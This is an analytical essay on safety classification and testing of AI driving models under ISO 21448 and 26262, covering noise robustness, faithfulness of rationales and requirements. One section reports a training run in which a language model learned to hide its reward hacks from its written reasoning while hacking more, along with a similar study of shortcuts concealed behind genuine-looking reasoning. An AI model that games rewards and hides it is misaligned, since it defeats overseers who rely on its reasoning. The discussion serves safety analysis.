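### Fog, noise and darkness

In May 2026, Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj of NVIDIA published *Lost in Fog*, which tests how physical conditions affect Alpamayo R1. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenes, once with clean images and once under each of eight artificial disturbances, for a total of about 18,000 trials. They used the same random seed for every run, so that any change in the model's text would come from the changed image and not from random sampling.

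In the table, σ is the strength of the camera noise. A value of 10 is typical of an ordinary sensor, and 70 is severe. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path. This error was 2.00 metres with clean images. For the scenes in each row, the last column gives the correlation between a change in the text and movement of the path.

| Disturbance | Rationale changed | Added path error | Correlation |
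|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 17% | 0.06 m | 0.64 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18% | 0.01 m | 0.64 |
| Image brightened by 60% | 32% | 0.06 m | 0.56 |
| Dense fog (visibility about 100 m) | 34% | 0.09 m | 0.50 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35% | 0.07 m | 0.50 |
| Image darkened by 60% | 39% | 0.05 m | 0.48 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 45% | 0.15 m | 0.44 |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 53% | 0.30 m | 0.38 |

In one changed rationale, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" became a statement that no critical road user needed attention. The model had lost track of the car ahead, but its text sounded just as certain as before. A driver or engineer could not have told from the text that the image was poor.

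Priyadershi and Frtunikj represent glare by brightening the whole image evenly, so their study doesn't really test low sun. A low sun erases one part of the image and leaves the rest usable, so its effect depends on whether the pedestrian is in the erased part.

Chance may also change the text more often than fog does. In the test by Mayumu and colleagues, new random numbers alone changed this model's rationale in 88 of 100 scenes. That is a far higher share than for fog, even allowing for their comparing three runs per scene instead of two. Many of the model's choices between words must therefore be close. Even with the random numbers fixed, a barely visible disturbance could change such a choice, which may explain why the weakest noise changed 18% of the texts but hardly affected the path error.

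### Why 0.53 matters more than 0.99

The study's main result is that the path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the rationale changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculated these figures by squaring the displacement of each of the path's 64 points, adding the squares and taking the square root, so neither figure is a distance on the road. If all points moved equally, each would have moved 2.7 metres when the rationale changed and half a metre when it didn't. The clean and disturbed paths were both only about two metres from the human driver's path on average, so they can't typically have been 21.8 metres apart. The study also describes deviations above 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but on this measure 5 metres is an average shift of about 60 centimetres.

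The ratio of 5.3 between the two figures doesn't depend on the units, and it shows that a changed text often accompanies a changed path. Across the eight types of disturbance, *Lost in Fog* reports a correlation of 0.99 between the share of changed texts and the average movement of the path. Across the 15,968 individual cases, the correlation is 0.53.

The 0.99 correlation comes from only eight points, each an average over 1,996 scenes. Severe noise changes more texts and moves more paths than light fog, so the averages rise together. They would do so even if changed texts and changed paths were unrelated within each type of disturbance. An engineer who wants to know whether a changed text in a particular scene means that the path has moved needs the correlation across individual cases, which is 0.53. At that level, whether the text changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far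 the path moved. The relationship is also weakest under the heaviest noise, when a warning would be most valuable.

Noise that hides the car ahead can change both the text and the path, so neither number shows that the text caused the shift. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their result is correlational. When Manalu and colleagues edited only the text, this model's path responded weakly to changes in meaning, so the noisy image is more likely to have caused most of the shift.

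The random numbers might also have contributed. Alpamayo draws random numbers for the text and then for the path. If both come from one sequence, a change in the text's length changes which numbers are used for the path, so the path changes regardless of the text's meaning. Fixing the path's random numbers separately would rule this out.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran a test that changed only the text, by cutting the rationale off after a single word fragment. The average path error was 2.06 metres with the full rationale and 2.33 metres with the truncated one. This is better evidence that writing a rationale helps this model, especially in lane changes. But the error may have risen only because a truncated rationale is unlike anything in the model's training, and the test does not measure whether the path follows the text's meaning.

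### One noise limit or several?

Developers have to state the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which ISO calls its *operational design domain*. A simple domain might allow camera noise up to σ = 50 everywhere. In June 2026, Priyadershi and Frtunikj argued against a single limit like this in *When and How Severely*, using the same 1,996 scenes. They call the analysis exploratory, and neither its limits nor its method comes from ISO 21448.

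For each type of scenario, they found the highest tested noise at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its value for clean images. The third column below converts that 15% into metres. "Severe" is the share of cases with a changed rationale whose path deviation fell into one of the two highest of six deviation groups, which have average shifts of roughly 10 and 16 metres.

| Scenario | Scenes | Extra error allowed | Noise limit σ (95% interval) | Severe |
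|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 0.29 m | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 0.20 m | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 0.26 m | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 0.23 m | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 0.47 m | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 0.37 m | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 0.32 m | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute the pattern to the precision each scenario requires. A traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, whereas nudging past a parked car depends on locating the lane boundary to within centimetres. A single limit of 50 would then be needlessly strict at intersections and too loose for nudging.

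These limits are weak evidence for the idea, although it makes sense. Every interval in the table includes both 50 and 70, so the data don't establish that the limits differ. The percentage rule also allows a larger increase in error in scenarios where the model is already inaccurate. According to *Lost in Fog*, the largest increase in error was 0.36 metres at stop signals and 0.34 metres when following a vehicle. Stop signals pass at the heaviest noise only because their allowance is 0.37 metres instead of 0.26.

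The differences in severity are harder to attribute to chance, because severe deviations were about four times as common at stop signals as in lane keeping. A model that switches between stopping and driving on changes its path by many metres, while an error in lane keeping usually stays small. The study has no data on collisions, so some of these deviations may have been harmless.

A single operating boundary is therefore inadequate mainly because it leaves out how severe a failure would be. Separate limits for each scenario would help, but a car can't leave its operating domain whenever it approaches a traffic light. On a city street it will meet several of these scenarios within a minute, so the strictest limit determines whether it may drive there at all. Scenario-specific limits are more useful for restricting manoeuvres. In heavy noise, for example, the car could wait behind a parked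 van instead of nudging past it.

### When somebody causes the failure on purpose

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its overview of causes assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The same false rationale can therefore fall under either standard, depending on its cause. For example, a model's misreading of a passenger's garbled request is a SOTIF problem if road noise garbled the words, but a cybersecurity problem if an intruder did so deliberately.

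*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) studied corrupted text inputs to two Alpamayo models. Small corruptions could change both the rationale and the driving, and could make accidents more frequent in simulation. Large changes in the rationale often came without large changes in the path, and vice versa. The paper is presented as a study of attacks, but the simulated drives used random corruptions and did not search for the most damaging ones, so those results are also relevant to accidental errors. A simple program that tidied the text before it reached the model made the corruptions much less effective, and it would work whether or not the corruption was deliberate.

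Some deliberate triggers fit neither standard well. Suppose a prankster stands beside the road in a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it to make robotaxis brake. The prankster hasn't broken into anything, so a cybersecurity team may not regard it as an attack. A SOTIF team may exclude it because it is deliberate, although ISO 21448 does cover the influence of other road users. Developers should explicitly assign such cases to one team.

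Malicious intent also changes the risk estimate. In ordinary traffic, a scene that occurs once in ten million kilometres adds little to the total risk, but an attacker who knows the car fails in that scene can stage it every day.

### Searching for triggers nobody has listed

Testers can cover physical conditions fairly systematically because most of them have a scale. If the model copes with visibility of 500 metres and of 100 metres, it will probably cope with 300. Semantic conditions have no such scale, so even if the model responds correctly to a stop sign on a pole and one on a T-shirt, testers can infer little about how it will respond to one painted on a lorry. Semantic conditions can also combine in many ways. Just 200 kinds of object give 1.3 million possible groups of three, and the position of each object matters too, since a fire hose is harmless on a fire engine but critical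 when it lies across the lane.

*Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) finds that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. It proposes a structured database that links scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. The database can help engineers apply what they already know to new situations, but someone still has to enter unusual objects, such as a fire hose. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that existing tools for generating scenarios and injecting faults test the driving system as a whole and do not target its language. The survey also identifies a problem with models that save time by reasoning in words only when a scene seems unusual. If such a model classifies an unusual scene as ordinary, it will not do the reasoning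 meant to handle it.

Adejumo and colleagues offer a practical way to generate semantic tests. Testers choose an object that normally requires a response, note where it usually appears, and then place it, or something that looks like it, where the correct response is different. They write down the correct and incorrect behaviour for the new scene and turn the description into a video. For the traffic lights on the lorry, the correct behaviour is to keep driving and the incorrect one is to brake. To test a rationale, testers would also list claims it must not contain, such as that a red light applies to the car.

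A driving model may behave differently on generated video if the images look unfamiliar, as Alpamayo 1.5 seems to have done in CARLA. Editing recordings of real traffic partly avoids this problem. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects from camera images, five annotators gave the best of three editing methods an average of 4.6 out of 5 for realism and accuracy. The researchers still had to check every edit, because a trace such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights could reveal the missing object.

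Testers also need a repeatable way to count errors. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked three general-purpose models to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston. A program then compared the lists with human labels, treating synonyms as equal. This method counts invented and missed objects consistently, but it covers only seven kinds of object, so overlooking anything else, such as a fire hose, would not count as an error.

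Testers could use the model's rationales to speed up the search for triggering conditions. They could run the model several times on each scene in a large collection of recordings and select the scenes where its rationales differ about what is there or what to do. These differences indicate where the model is uncertain, though they don't prove that a scene is hazardous, and finding them is much faster than waiting for a crash in simulation. The method would miss scenes in which the model is consistently wrong, so testers would still need human-designed scenes and incident reports.

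Testers should also test many kinds of scenes rather than many versions of a few. When Adejumo and colleagues tested an AI monitor on 15 families of scenes, one family, about a mural on the road, accounted for 21 of the monitor's 42 errors. Without that family, the test would have found only half as many errors.

Testers can roughly estimate how often new kinds of trigger will cause failures by counting the kinds they have met only once. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, if 60 of 400 observed failures are each the only one of their kind, about 15% of future failures will be of a kind not yet seen. The result depends on how testers define a kind. If they count every stop sign in an odd place as one kind, the estimate will be low and may give false reassurance, because a model that ignores a stop sign on a T-shirt may still brake for one on a lorry.

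## How would unfaithful reasoning be classified?

Testers who use rationales to search for triggering conditions assume that a rationale gives the real reason for the car's action. Suppose a car stops at a crossing because the car ahead stopped, but its model outputs the rationale "Stop for the pedestrian." A pedestrian is present and the car does stop, so the rationale passes any check against the scene or the path. It is still unfaithful, and a tester who believes it will record the wrong trigger.

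Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 has a class for unfaithful reasoning. Their definitions allow at least six classifications, and the choice depends more on who uses the reasoning and how the model came to write it than on the reasoning itself.

### Two definitions of faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, divide a rationale into three steps. The first, z₁, describes the scene, z₂ justifies a move, and z₃ states the manoeuvre, such as "follow the lead vehicle, keep lane". If o is what the model observes and a is the planned path, a faithful model works as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before it:

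o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

*Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the text really is a link in this chain. In symbols, for any step k and any replacement text z′ₖ,

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The left side is the probability of each path after someone overwrites step k without changing the images or the earlier steps. On the right, the model writes any remaining steps from the new text, and the path depends only on the last step. E is the average over the ways the model might write those remaining steps. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model has to plan a right turn, even if the images alone would have led it to stay in its lane.

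*Behavioural faithfulness* is easier to measure because nobody has to overwrite anything. A judge looks at five pairs and decides whether the two parts of each pair fit together in meaning:

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

Each R is 1 for a fit and 0 for a mismatch, so a single mismatch makes F zero. The last pair compares the path directly with the justification, in case the path carries out the stated manoeuvre but not for the stated purpose.

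### Why passing every check is not proof

Two models could approach the same crossing and both stop for a pedestrian. The first detects the pedestrian, generates "Pedestrian on the crossing, so I will stop" and plans its path from that sentence. The second plans the stop directly from the images, and its text generator produces the same sentence because that sentence usually accompanies a stop. The scene, text and path are identical, so F is 1 for both models, and it would still be 1 after a thousand such scenes. Only overwriting the text distinguishes them. If the text is replaced with "The crossing is empty, so I will continue", the first model drives on and the second still stops.

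Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also state the converse, that a mechanistically faithful model must pass all five checks, but their proof assumes that a step generated from the previous one also fits it in meaning, which isn't always true. Alpamayo 1.5's text about speed bumps affected its path in the simulator, so the rationale was at least partly faithful, but it would fail the first check because there were no speed bumps. Engineers therefore have to distinguish false rationales, which misdescribe the scene, from unfaithful ones, which may describe it accurately but aren't the reason the car acted.

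The mechanistic definition, taken literally, is also too strict for driving. "Keep lane" doesn't contain the curvature of the road, so a path decoder that received only those words couldn't follow a bend. Alpamayo's decoder receives the images at every step and would satisfy the definition only if its output didn't depend on them. A more workable requirement is that changing the stated reason changes the path in the corresponding direction, while the images supply the details.

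### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 recorded scenes to find out whether training that improves the path also improves the reasoning. One version had learned only by imitation, and the other had also learned by reinforcement. For each scene, an annotator saw the image and the reasoning text from both versions, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then counted how often the second version planned the more accurate path.

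The model's lateral accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where its text also improved. But it often improved when neither version's text fitted the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the older version's text. When the two versions wrote similar text, longitudinal accuracy improved about equally whether or not that text was grounded in the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive, which seems right. Three yes-or-no judgements sort 200 scenes into as many as eight groups. With 25 scenes in a group, the share of wins is uncertain by about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Nobody edited the texts, so the comparison can't show what caused any path. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat a more accurate path as evidence of better reasoning.

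The team then trained a critic called Pinocchio to carry out the five checks automatically. They labelled its training data with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose judgements had matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They used the critic's scores as a reward to train their own planner on about 100,000 US driving scenes, then tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

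| Training | All five checks passed | Description fits the scene | Path carries out the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Path accuracy and a judge comparing the text with reference reasoning | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

Pinocchio achieved a large gain over the accuracy reward alone and increased the average path error by only about 4%. Its lead over the other judge is much smaller, and its planner described the scene correctly less often. Gemini also scored the final test, so part of the gain may come from the planner learning what Gemini accepts. More than a third of the outputs still failed at least one check.

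In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner responded properly in both text and path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance.

### One sentence for many paths

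A rationale can also be too vague to check for faithfulness. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, ran Alpamayo on 1,181 ordinary recorded scenes. They then gave only the rationales to a separate language model, Qwen3-14B, and asked it to predict whether each planned path would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right in 84.3% of cases.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because only 24.5% of the paths came to rest and a reader who always predicted "no stop" would have been right 75.5% of the time. The published percentages imply that the reader expected a stop in about 382 scenes, but the path kept moving in 139 of them. In 46 other scenes, the path came to rest although the reader expected the car to continue. In some of the 139, the car may have been braking as stated but needed more than 6.4 seconds to stop.

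The model wrote only 258 different rationales for all these scenes, and 36.9% of the scenes had a rationale that also appeared with the opposite outcome. A single stop among hundreds of scenes with the same rationale is enough to include all of them in that percentage. The most common rationale, about keeping distance to the lead vehicle, appeared in 245 scenes, with paths from 10 to 208 metres long. It may have been true and faithful in every scene, because keeping distance can mean crawling in a traffic jam or driving at nearly 120 km/h on a motorway.

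The study shows that many of the rationales are compatible with almost any speed, which makes them poor evidence of why the car did or didn't stop. It doesn't show that a third of them are unfaithful. Feng and colleagues also found that deliberately altering the camera images could change the planned path, even into a collision, without changing a word of the rationale.

### Insufficiency, or no safety class at all?

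The definitions below come from the standards, but the standards do not apply them to unfaithful rationales. The first candidate is *no safety class*. An unfaithful sentence, like a false one, is at most a potential insufficiency until someone shows that it can contribute to harm. Leaving it unclassified also saves a lot of work, since a model that makes ten plans per second writes 36,000 rationales an hour. But this classification holds only as long as nobody uses the text. If another team starts mining the logs a year later, the same sentences need a class even though the model hasn't changed.

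*Performance insufficiency* is a suitable label for unfaithfulness in current technology. Even a planner trained for consistency fails Foutter and colleagues' checks in 39% of cases, and those checks are less strict than the mechanistic definition. However, ISO 21448 calls for a triggering condition, and the meaning of ORION's text seems not to affect its path in any scene. The trigger could be any scene in which the real basis for the decision fails. For the car that stops only because the car ahead does, that would be a crossing with a pedestrian and no car ahead.

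A *specification insufficiency* exists if something depends on the reasoning text being faithful but the developers never required faithfulness. This is probably common, because a requirement for reasoning-action consistency is easily mistaken for a faithfulness requirement. The main objection is that an untestable requirement is useless, and nobody can confirm from a log that a system meets the requirement "the rationale shall state the real cause".

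Developers could set a narrower requirement that the planned stop disappears in at least 95% of scenes when testers erase the object that the rationale gives as the reason for stopping. Foutter and colleagues use the same idea in their example of a car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree and should drive straight on without the tree. This tests whether the object affected the plan, not whether the text did, but an engineer looking for triggers needs to know about the object. The requirement would need an exception for scenes with two good reasons to stop, because a car facing both a pedestrian and a red light should still stop when the pedestrian is erased.

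### When a training mistake hides the reason

A fault is *systematic* only if it has a definite cause in development. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of its safety-analysis software, adds that changes to the design or the production process can prevent the resulting failures. A mistake in the training set-up is such a cause, but the fact that the network learned to reason unfaithfully is not.

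*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a mistake at Google. While training a language model, developers accidentally applied to its written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the error. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it taught the model to stop writing about them.

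*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, vocabulary related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

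In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty was the cause. The run was small, contributed to no production model and had nothing to do with driving, so it doesn't show how often a VLA would develop the same fault. The mechanism could still apply to driving models. If developers penalise a model for following too closely and the penalty also affects its text, the car may keep tailgating while its rationales stop mentioning the gap.

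The case against this class is that the same symptom can appear without any mistake. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with open models and a *KL penalty*, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier version. The researchers chose this setting deliberately, and with the penalty the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. An engineer can't tell a mistake from a deliberate choice by reading rationales and needs the training records, ideally with a comparison run like Google's.

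It is more useful to class unfaithful reasoning as systematic only when the developers departed from their own plan. Calling all of it systematic would avoid the classification problem, and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read that way, but the class would then no longer indicate what to repair.

### A lost safety mechanism or bad evidence

Two further classes describe how unfaithful text affects the safety work around the car. If a runtime monitor reads the rationale, unfaithful text can amount to the *undetected loss of a safety mechanism*. The ISO 26262 vocabulary has a similar example, in which a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail in the same way, the difference stays small and the system keeps running. A monitor that compares the text with the path has the same weakness if one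 error affects both.

"Loss" may be the wrong word, because a monitor that reads only the text could never detect such an error. ISO 21448's *multiple-point functional insufficiency*, an insufficiency that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with others, is a closer term than ISO 26262's *dual-point failure*, which requires two independent faults. Whichever term is used, the developers can't take credit for the monitor in scenes where the text may be unfaithful.

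The last candidate is a *defect in the safety case's evidence*. Ansys defines the safety case as an argument that the safety goals are complete and satisfied, based on evidence from the development work. Under ISO 26262, a confirmation review has to establish that a document provides "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to functional safety. A file of 10,000 sensible rationales doesn't meet that standard for the claim that the car stops for the right reasons, unless someone has shown that the rationales are faithful. An advantage of this class is that nobody has to prove a link to a hazard first. The danger is that a team could treat the defect as a paperwork problem, delete the file from the safety case and close the issue without changing the car.

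### Three questions

Of the six classes, performance insufficiency, specification insufficiency and systematic fault are causes, while a lost safety mechanism and defective evidence are consequences. One unfaithful rationale can therefore belong to both a cause class and a consequence class, so the following procedure, which isn't in either standard, often gives two answers.

1. Who or what relies on the text? If the developers can prove that nothing and nobody does, the rationale has no safety class and the procedure ends. If a monitor relies on it, the consequence is a lost safety mechanism. If an investigator or the safety case does, it is defective evidence. If the path decoder, a driver or a remote operator does, the consequence is whatever the car or the person may do wrong.
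2. Did the developers specify faithfulness? If they needed it and set no testable requirement, there is a specification insufficiency.
3. Is the cause an identifiable development error? If so, it is a systematic fault and ISO 26262 applies, whatever the answer to the second question. If there was a requirement and nobody can find an error, it is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448.

The third question should count as answered only after someone has compared the actual training set-up with the intended one, including which rewards and penalties could affect the reasoning text. Without that comparison, the absence of a known error is a weak basis for a classification, because the team may not have looked for one.

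Here are five cases. The second is based on an example from Foutter and colleagues, and the others are hypothetical.

| Case | Relies on the text | Specified? | Development error? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safe path, false reason: the car stops because the car ahead does, and the model writes "Stop for the pedestrian" | Safety case | No | None found | Defective evidence; specification insufficiency |
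| B. Sound reason, unsafe path: the model writes that it will yield to a cyclist, but the path doesn't slow down | Path decoder, by design | Yes, as consistency | None found | Performance insufficiency |
| C. Unsafe path, matching reason: the model pulls out past a bus from habit and writes "The oncoming lane is clear" | Runtime monitor | Yes | None found | Lost safety mechanism; performance insufficiency |
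| D. Hidden reason: a misdirected penalty teaches the model not to mention that it is following too closely | Test engineers | Yes | Yes | Defective evidence; systematic fault |
| E. The same sentence as in A, but the software deletes it and the developers have proved isolation | Nobody | No | None found | No safety class |

In case B, the text is appropriate but the planned path is wrong. Foutter and colleagues inserted a cyclist into a street scene, and Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about yielding but a path that steered without braking. A planner trained only for path accuracy generated text stating that it should slow down, then a path that sped up. Both paths would be hazardous without any text, so the fault should be classified under the part of the model that generates the path. Classifying it as "unfaithful reasoning" could lead to a bad repair, because developers could also make the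 text match the path by training the model to write "Continue past the cyclist," which would leave the cyclist no safer. The mismatch is useful while it exists because a monitor can detect it.

Case C is more dangerous because the monitor has nothing to detect. Usually the oncoming lane is clear, so the sentence is true and the manoeuvre is safe. When a motorcycle is coming, the model still pulls out and writes the same sentence, and the monitor accepts it.

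Case D would become a performance insufficiency if the reasoning text had omitted the short gap because of a setting that the developers chose deliberately. The car would be equally dangerous, but the repair would be different. After a training accident like Google's, the developers can correct the training set-up, retrain the model and check whether the short gap appears in its reasoning text again. Without an identifiable error to correct, they may have to stop relying on the text.

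A and E contain the same sentence and differ only in how it is used. Both standards are about risk to people, so the class depends on that use and doesn't just describe the defect.

### Does a safe path make a false reason harmless?

Many engineers would object to classifying case A at all. They would argue that the car stopped and nobody was in danger, so it shouldn't matter whether the model correctly explained why it stopped.

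This is correct for a single journey. But testing is also supposed to help engineers predict what the car will do on other journeys, and for that they need to know what it was responding to. ISO devotes a clause to identifying potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the rationales are "Stop for the pedestrian", a team may mark pedestrians at crossings as a known scenario that the car handles. The real trigger was the braking car ahead, so a crossing with a pedestrian and no car ahead remains unknown and may be hazardous.

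As a hypothetical example, suppose the car stopped in all 200 test runs with a pedestrian on the crossing. If the runs are comparable, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the car fails in no more than 1.5% of such scenes. But if another car was braking ahead in 190 of the runs, only ten tested whether the car stops for the pedestrian alone. With ten successes, the upper bound on that failure rate is 26% at the same confidence level.

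The recordings would show the car ahead whatever the model wrote, so a careful team could notice the problem without reading any rationales. The false reason is harmful because it makes the team less likely to look. It can also weaken the monitoring of cars already on the road, because engineers who believe the car responds to pedestrians won't search the fleet's data for crossings without a car ahead.

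The objection does hold if nobody uses the rationales to decide which scenarios are understood. A team that varies its test scenes systematically has less need for the model's reasons. In case A, the team can check the rationale with little effort by repeating some of the 190 runs without the car ahead. If the test vehicle still stops, the rationale may have been right. If it doesn't, the team has found a hazardous scenario that it had already marked as safe.

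## Do ISO 26262's development methods work for a reasoning model?

Repeating a test without the car ahead examines a driving model from the outside. ISO 26262 also calls for developers to examine the software's internals and show that they built it carefully. The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which covers software development from requirements through architecture, unit design and unit testing to integration. ISO confirmed this edition in 2024. According to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the third edition will tailor Part 6 to machine learning. Omnex reports that Part 6 drew about 300 comments on the first draft, more than any other part.

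*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that Part 6 of ISO 26262 assumes rigorous development makes software failures acceptably rare. Part 6 doesn't require developers to measure how often their software fails. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the first edition, from coding guidelines to test coverage. They then estimated what share of the verification and testing methods engineers could still apply to machine learning, giving double weight to those ISO highly recommends.

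| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers can't interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A VLA usually has both problems, so at most 26% and 52% of the methods remain applicable. Even these limits overstate how useful the methods are, because the scores measure whether engineers can apply a method, not whether it would find anything.

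ISO/PAS 8800 adapts Part 6 of ISO 26262 to AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the focus shifts from the implementation to data and tools. Ordinary code, such as the AI-free pre-processing component described in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), stays under ISO 26262 even inside an AI system.

### A requirement that a tester can check

The requirements step is meant to catch gaps and contradictions before anyone builds the software. It also applies to a reasoning model, and may matter more for one, because engineers can't make up for a vague requirement by reading the design later.

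A tester couldn't use the requirement "The rationale shall be correct". It doesn't define "correct", and even with written criteria, the annotators in the study by Yu, Feng and Elbaum disagreed about 6 of 19 hazardous scenes. It doesn't specify where or how quickly the model has to be correct. It also allows no errors. A model that produces 36,000 rationales an hour and gets one in a thousand wrong would violate it 36 times an hour, mostly without any effect on safety.

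*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a better example to follow. Its example component must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. This requirement defines an object, a condition and a tolerance. But a detector that completely misses every twentieth sign could still reach 95% of frames, so the tolerance should apply to signs, not frames. Hawkins also requires that, where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of those frames, or that it must never report a sign that isn't there with more than 99% confidence.

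The following illustrative requirement for the pedestrian at the kerb is meant to avoid both problems. It is not taken from ISO or Hawkins.

> The rationale shall contain the statement PERSON AHEAD when the vehicle is travelling at 20 to 50 km/h in daylight, a person is up to 40 metres ahead and either in the vehicle's lane or within 1.5 metres of the lane's edge, and the front camera shows at least half of the person's body. The statement shall appear within 0.5 seconds after all these conditions are met and remain until any of them ends, with no gap longer than 0.2 seconds. The model shall achieve this in at least 99.9% of such encounters.

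PERSON AHEAD belongs to a fixed list of statements, each with a written definition. For example, a person on a scooter counts, but a person on a poster doesn't. The half second comes from the earlier calculation that full braking has to begin within 1.3 seconds, and it leaves 0.8 seconds for everything else. To support 99.9% with 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 encounters without a failure, or about 4,740 with one failure. They can't count each frame as a separate encounter, because fifty frames of the same pedestrian are nearly the same test.

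A model could pass by always writing PERSON AHEAD, so the developers need a second requirement. When nobody is within five metres of the lane, the statement may appear at most once in ten hours of driving for longer than 0.2 seconds. When the nearest person is between 1.5 and 5 metres from the lane, either answer is acceptable, so testers don't have to argue about borderline cases.

The 99.9% also needs a justification. Suppose a city taxi passes 50 people beside its lane every hour and one in 10,000 steps out in front of it. If the model misses one person in a thousand, regardless of who steps out, it will miss someone who steps out about once in 200,000 hours. An acceptance criterion of one such event per million hours would then require a model that misses one-fifth as many people, or a second detector that catches four out of five misses. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated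 driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already broken down the vehicle-level criterion in this way, although they often can't for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues set a precedent for the fixed vocabulary by giving the models and the human annotators the same eight written rules, so that a program could score the answers. The best of their three models, all now outdated, listed every object correctly in only 28.7% of the images. It missed 1,591 objects and reported 252 that weren't there. But one rule excluded people on pavements, so it would exclude the pedestrian at the kerb. Developers therefore have to derive the vocabulary from the hazard analysis rather than just taking it from a perception benchmark.

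A fixed list also loses some of the benefit of using language, because it may not include a statement for something unusual, such as a fire hose across the lane. Developers could let the model write freely and apply the requirement only to the listed statements, but they would then need a rule for cases where the free text contradicts a listed statement.

### Data requirements instead of a readable design

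In ordinary software, engineers translate a requirement into a design that others can review. For a trained model, the training data largely takes the place of that design. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets, analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, and link each dataset requirement to the safety requirements it supports.

In the pedestrian example, this link would reveal a conflict between the requirement above and the training data. Under NVIDIA's labelling rules, the training texts would rarely mention a person standing at the kerb, so a model trained on them would be unlikely to meet the requirement. The developers would have to add a data requirement such as "every training text shall contain PERSON AHEAD whenever the condition holds, whether or not the driver reacted".

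Checks on training data can easily miss problems. Hawkins uses about 52,000 German images for a car that will drive in Britain. The checks in his example cover the camera and remove signs that British roads don't have. They don't address the fact that Germans drive on the right, which puts most signs on the other side of the road. This may be a minor problem for a sign detector, but a VLA trained on such data could learn that the oncoming lane is always on the left.

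### Architecture and units

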